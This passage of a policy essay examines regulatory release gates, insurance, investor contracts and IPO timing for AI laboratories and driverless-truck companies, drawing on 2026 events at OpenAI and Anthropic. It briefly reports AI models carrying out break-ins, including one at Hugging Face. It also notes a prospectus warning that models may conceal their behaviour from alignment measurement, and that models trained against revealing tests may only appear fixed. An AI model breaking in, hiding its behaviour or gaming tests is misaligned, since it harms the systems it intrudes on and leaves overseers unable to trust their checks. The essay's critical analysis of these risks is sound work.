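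A time limit on a regulator's decision does less harm if the product still cannot launch when the limit passes without a decision, because the company then has a reason to supply complete evidence early. However, a slow or understaffed regulator could then hold up a good product indefinitely. Rules can reduce that risk by starting the time limit only when the evidence is complete and by requiring the regulator to explain any extension, instead of fining it for being late.

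Rules that can stop a launch may also favour rich companies. Suppose a review costs $5 million. OpenAI earns that in a little over an hour, but a start-up that spends $1 million a month would lose five months of runway. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Fazl Barez of Oxford University worries about companies "capturing regulation for their benefit", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

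Regulators could demand less evidence from products that can do less harm, and public funds could pay for some of the tests. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a small fleet of trucks can be as dangerous per mile as a large one. Requiring safety evidence before launch can also help a small company that does careful work. Starsky's investors could ignore its safety engineering, but they would have had to value it if no competitor could launch without similar evidence.

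The hardest objection to answer is that companies can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Barez points out that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. OpenAI built one of its tests for Astra from the Hugging Face break-in, so a perfect score on it would be more reassuring if Astra also did well on tests its developers had never seen. Assessors can keep some of their tests secret and compare their predictions with what happens after launch. These checks work for failures that are common enough to measure. For rare ones, assessors still have to rely on judgement, and they may accept an unsound safety case because it is well written.

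### Which gates have changed a decision

The table ranks the gates by how clearly they changed what a company did, whatever their formal powers.

| Rank | Gate | What changed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding government orders and permits | Anthropic withdrew two models, and Cruise stopped its driverless service in California | Both orders came after launch |
| 2 | Government requests | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected customers | OpenAI might have limited access anyway |
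| 3 | OpenAI's internal reviews | It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and delayed GPT-6 Astra | A public break-in may have mattered more than the framework |
| 4 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It formally requested two delays | The models and reasons are secret |
| 5 | Anthropic's scaling policy | The company built stronger protections | Its 2026 pause came after it had dropped the promise |
| 6 | Outside assessors and protected employees | They supplied evidence and warnings | Others decided whether to act |
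| 7 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the voluntary framework | No delay on public record | They may have had effects in private |

Government action ranks first partly because it is public. If a board persuades executives to wait a month, the public may never find out, so the committee and the trust could deserve to rank higher. The ranking also doesn't measure whether a decision was wise. For instance, the export controls kept two models from customers for 19 days, but it isn't clear that this made anyone safer.

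Most of these gates acted on models or services that already existed. A company that has to withdraw a finished model loses revenue, but it still has the method and will probably use it again. OpenAI's hold on its large training run is the main exception, because it came before the company had built the model. Even then, the changes OpenAI published were mostly to monitoring, security and how it rewards good behaviour, and it continued to use reinforcement learning.

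## Financing that leaves time for verification

Most release gates apply to a product that already exists. Investors and insurers can influence a company earlier, because founders usually have to accept their terms before the engineers choose a method.

### Charging founders for expected harm

In the example with two methods, founders with 12 months of cash chose the opaque method B over the checkable method A because B was more likely to win the next round and other people would bear the harm if it failed. Suppose the law now requires the company to buy insurance before it launches, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. A has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so its premium is 10. B has a 10 percent chance of causing the same loss, so its premium is 100, which is everything the founders stood to gain.

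The founders pay the premium only if they win funding and launch. A is then worth 0.30 × (99 − 10) = 26.7 to them, and B is worth 0.70 × (90 − 100) = −7, so they choose A even without extra runway.

In theory, a liability rule that made the founders pay for all the damage would give the same figures as insurance. Insurance works better for a start-up with little money because the company pays the premium before the launch, while it still has money.

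The insurer has to know how often B fails, which is hard because nobody can verify B. If the insurer guesses 5 percent, the premium is 50, B is worth 28 to the founders, and they go back to B. They prefer A only if the insurer's estimate is above about 5.2 percent. An insurer could instead assume a high failure rate until the company shows that it is lower. Evidence that cut the estimate from 10 percent to 5 would then save the founders 50, giving them a financial reason to do the kind of safety work that Starsky's investors ignored.

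Insurance also works only up to the amount that insurers can pay. If the policy in the example covered 200 of the 1,000, B's premium would fall to 20 and the founders would choose B again. This limit is likely to matter for AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance is therefore a more promising remedy for driverless trucks, whose crashes are mostly of a size that insurers already cover.

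### Paying for verified results

Investors could also hold back part of the founders' reward until somebody confirms that the method is safe enough. Suppose the company has 12 months of cash, and an assessor has a 90 percent chance of confirming in time that A is safe enough and a 10 percent chance for B.

| Share of reward held back | Founders expect from A | Founders expect from B |
|---|---|---|
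| None | 29.7 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| 70% | 27.6 | 23.3 |

The founders switch to A when investors hold back more than about 62 percent, so a token bonus for safety would not change their choice. The contract also helps only if A, the more checkable method, can be checked in time. If A had only the same 10 percent chance as B of being ready for the assessor, the founders would prefer B however much the investors held back.

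The company also needs money for testing before it has the evidence that would release a payment. The start-up with 20 trucks would need 75 years to drive 275 million miles, so a payment that depended on its death rate would come too late to help. Investors would have to pay for the testing in advance and tie later payments to results that the company can reach, such as a low rate of reported crashes or a completed part of the safety case.

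A payment that depends on the launch itself has the opposite effect. In 2018 General Motors announced that SoftBank's Vision Fund would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million at the start and $1.35 billion once the cars were ready for commercial deployment. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in February 2022 and said that this had triggered the second payment. General Motors bought SoftBank's stake a few weeks later and invested the $1.35 billion itself. The condition had no deadline, which gave Cruise some freedom to wait, but the payment also gave Cruise a financial incentive to be optimistic when judging its own readiness.

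Somebody else therefore has to judge the results. Existing investors are a poor choice, since a good result raises the value of the shares they already hold. An assessor the company hires has the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Contracts between drug companies often avoid this problem by tying payments to FDA approval, which neither side controls. Most US states have no equivalent approval for driverless trucks, so the nearest substitute may be an assessor the insurer chooses and pays a fixed fee, since the insurer loses money if the assessor is too lenient. The investors, the founders and the assessor should agree on the tests when the first money arrives, because six months before the cash runs out everybody involved will want the company to pass.

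### Making a flattering result expensive

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy for window dressing does not require an assessor. The investor holds a convertible security, which begins as something like a loan and can be exchanged for a share of the company. After seeing the early results, the investor can stop funding the company, continue and keep the loan, or continue and convert. Window dressing makes the investor less likely to stop but more likely to convert, which leaves the founder owning less of the company if it succeeds.

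In an example with invented numbers, a sound company will be worth 100 and a weak one 35. The loan repays 40, or the company's full value if that is less, unless it is converted into 60 percent of the shares.

| Results the investor sees | What the investor does | Founder of a sound company gets | Founder of a weak company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | Keeps the loan | 60 | 0 |
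| Excellent | Converts | 40 | 14 |

Suppose a sound company that reports honestly has a 10 percent chance of poor results, 60 percent of fair ones and 30 percent of excellent ones. Its founder's expected reward is 48. Polishing the demo changes the chances to 2, 18 and 80 percent and lowers the expected reward to 42.8. With an ordinary loan that never converts, the same polishing would have raised the expected reward from 54 to 58.8.

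The terms of the loan have to be right. If it converted into only 40 percent of the shares, the founder of a sound company would get 60 whether the results were fair or excellent, and would again profit from polishing them.

In this example the security does not restrain the founder of a weak company, who gets nothing if the investor keeps the loan and 14 if the investor converts by mistake. It does restrain founders who believe in their companies, because they would lose something by giving up shares. This is a limitation, but many founders who polish demos probably do believe in their companies.

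The effect on the choice of method is less clear. Conversion costs the founder something whenever early results look excellent, whether or not anyone has manipulated them. It might make method B a little less attractive, but it would also penalise a team whose method really was better.

Convertible securities are also not new. Nearly all the financings that Kaplan and Strömberg studied used convertible preferred shares, so any benefit they bring is presumably already reflected in how start-ups behave. Investors usually convert when the company is sold or goes public, which may be years after the demo, so a founder worried about the next six months may not give conversion much thought.

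### Evidence on longer horizons

Giving teams more time might be simpler than changing the terms of payment. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested a similar idea in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding biomedical researchers in the US. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, funds a scientist for five years at a time, treats the first review leniently, and phases the money out over two years if it decides not to renew. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and a scientist whose project fails may well lose the next grant.

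The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the institute's scientists, then compared how each group's work changed. They estimated that the institute's funding led its scientists to publish 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. Its scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work.

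The institute's scientists also moved into new lines of research more often. This is some of the best evidence that funding terms affect which methods people choose, as well as how carefully they work. But longer funding led scientists to try less familiar ideas, which fits poorly with the claim about deadlines, because that claim implies that short funding would have this effect. Like the drug companies with little cash to spare, the scientists under pressure seem to have stayed closer to what they knew.

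The study doesn't show that long funding makes products safer, because citations don't measure how well anyone has checked a method. Tolerance of failure helps a scientist, who risks losing some years of work, but it could be dangerous in a company about to launch a driving system that can kill someone if it fails. The institute also chose exceptional scientists and gave them generous budgets, and the study can't fully separate the effects of time, money and freedom. Its lesson for companies is only that people who expect their funder to forgive an early disappointment will start work that takes longer to show results, which could mean verifying a method or developing an ambitious opaque one.

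Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studied what happens when a company moves from a few private investors to a stock market. Bernstein compared US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003 and completed the listing with others that filed and then withdrew. Simply comparing public and private companies would mislead, because companies choose when to list, often just after a success. Many of the companies that withdrew did so because the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed. A market-wide fall has little to do with the quality of one company's research, so it works somewhat like a random draw.

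The companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but other inventors cited those patents roughly 40 percent less. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying outside technology.

Bernstein's results fit the idea that managers of public companies avoid projects that are slow or hard to explain. The decline in patent influence was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. But less influential patents aren't necessarily less safe, and a public company that prefers modest, familiar projects might be choosing projects that are easier to verify. The study is stronger evidence that a change of owners affects what engineers work on than evidence that a stock market listing would make an AI laboratory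 careless.

### Corporate parents

A project that a large company funds from its own profits can avoid raising money from investors. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took no outside investment until 2020. For those 11 years, nobody there had to prepare a demo for venture capitalists, and the company could put safety drivers in its first commercial cars without worrying that an investor would withdraw.

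Cruise also had a rich parent, General Motors, which bought it in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In December 2024, 14 months after the San Francisco crash, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Because General Motors owned about 90 percent of Cruise, Cruise's managers had nobody else to persuade, whereas a start-up that one investor turns down can ask another.

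The two parent companies had different competing expenses, and Alphabet's advertising business brings in far more cash than a car manufacturer's factories. In July 2024, five months before General Motors withdrew, Alphabet committed another $5 billion to Waymo. Waymo also had a better record by then, which may have made patience easier to justify. Two companies are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the owner's patience and how much from the project's promise.

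Having a corporate parent doesn't remove the pressure to impress someone. Employees of Uber's self-driving unit worried about the chief executive's ride in one of its cars because he could close the unit whenever he liked. A start-up with 18 months of cash at least knows when it will find out whether it can continue. A parent that wanted engineers to spend two years on verification would have to commit two years of funding and say in advance what could end the project early.

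### Funding terms with a date

Some investors write a deadline into the contract. OpenAI's investors reportedly did so in October 2024, giving it two years to restructure. The next round, which SoftBank announced in spring 2025, had a similar term. The total could reach $40 billion, but could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in late October, about two months before that deadline.

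Terms like these can clearly influence a company, since $20 billion is a lot to lose over a missed date. But they did not specify what evidence OpenAI needed before releasing a model. Investors who made $20 billion depend on a corporate restructuring could presumably have made some of it depend on an outside safety assessment, but there is no public sign that they asked for one.

### OpenAI decides not to list in 2026

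Primack (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that by early June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. An IPO is a funding round with an unusually visible date, and both companies had to decide what to do about theirs during a summer when their own models were committing break-ins.

Sam Altman said in an interview on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Given what was happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he said, as reported by Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list and had to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could cooperate. He also argued that OpenAI must be free to put its mission ahead of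 its shareholders' interests. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quoted him as saying he was happy to do this work on safety and cooperation as a private company.

Safety can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The New York Times reported then that a top consideration was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. Altman was also holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By then OpenAI's losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it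 on revenue.

Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that Altman did not blame the markets for the delay. Altman may be partly right. An earlier listing was still possible in August but not in September, and a lot of bad news about safety came out in between. But a chief executive gives up little by citing safety when the listing would have been difficult anyway, so his explanation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay were expensive.

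OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that autumn is stronger evidence, because the company was seeking private money at the time. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. A company that always put fundraising first would have been very reluctant to cancel a new model in the middle of a round.

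The round went badly. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November. At the start of December it was giving investors more time and aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the round struggled because investors disliked how fast OpenAI was spending and how little they could see of its finances. Neither report gives the cancelled model as a reason.

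### Anthropic weighs a model before its listing

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Six days later, Wang, Hu and Vinn reported for Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra (*Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026).

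The report, based on three sources, shows how a rival's launch can become a funding problem within weeks. Fifteen days after its release, Astra accounted for about 13 percent of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, against about 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some potential investors told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market for business tools. Others thought Anthropic's lead was too large for one model to threaten. Anthropic declined to comment, but one source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision.

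Anthropic did not release a model straight away, and its listing was also delayed. It published its prospectus on 26 October. Kitson's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026) reported that the company announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with the listing due the same month. The models were up to 30 percent faster than the previous versions and cost 20 percent less, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026). It isn't clear whether either was the model under discussion in September.

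The shares began trading on 19 November, ten days after the announcement. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The timing is weak evidence, though it looks suspicious. Anthropic releases models often, and the seven weeks between the Reuters report and the launch were enough for at least some testing. Even if the listing did set the date, the sources described a decision about when to release a model that Anthropic had already developed. None mentioned that the company had passed over a method that was easier to verify.

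Going public made Anthropic disclose some uncomfortable facts. In its prospectus, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at concealing their behaviour. Investors bought the shares anyway. As with the structural biologists' database, publishing evidence about quality did little to change what people rewarded.

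Anthropic is now listed, but its voting structure gives its managers some protection from stock market pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Shareholders who wanted faster launches would therefore find it very hard to remove the managers. If Bernstein's finding about secure chief executives applies here, the listing should change Anthropic's research less than it would change most companies'. However, the founders still own shares worth billions of dollars, which gives them their own reason to care about the share price.

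### Enough money and still a rival

Neither company was close to running out of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) treated Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the same months as a sign of heavy spending. Mowshowitz's explanation fits the cash figures much better: as Anthropic became more valuable, so did notes that investors could convert into its shares, and an accounting rule required the company to record that increase as a loss.

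OpenAI projected that it would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Investors had committed $122 billion in March. If they all pay, that covers both years with $37 billion left over.

Private capital relieved one kind of pressure, the need to raise money by a certain date. OpenAI could postpone its listing by a year, while Theranos and Starsky could not have delayed a funding round that long. Anthropic could also have waited, at least for a while. It had promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash, so it would eventually need more money, but nothing suggests that it needed the money in November.

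The rivalry remained, and money made it worse in some ways. Anthropic had $131 billion available and considered an earlier launch because of Astra. OpenAI waited to go public, and Anthropic raised money from public investors first. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, as Landymore reports. Altman's decision to wait may have been right, but other executives will have noticed what followed. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that it expects everything in Amodei's plan except permanent access for outside evaluators to require the whole industry's participation.

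Extra funding for one company doesn't stop its competitors from launching first, but investors who own shares in several laboratories might help. They gain little when one of their companies launches a month sooner and takes customers from another, and they could lose a great deal if an accident damages the whole industry. They could make each company's funding depend on the same outside tests, so that none would fall behind the others by taking the time to pass them. Competition law might be an obstacle, and Google wouldn't need their money because it can pay for its models out of its own profits. Investors would also have to want the evidence, and so far those buying AI shares have mostly asked about revenue.
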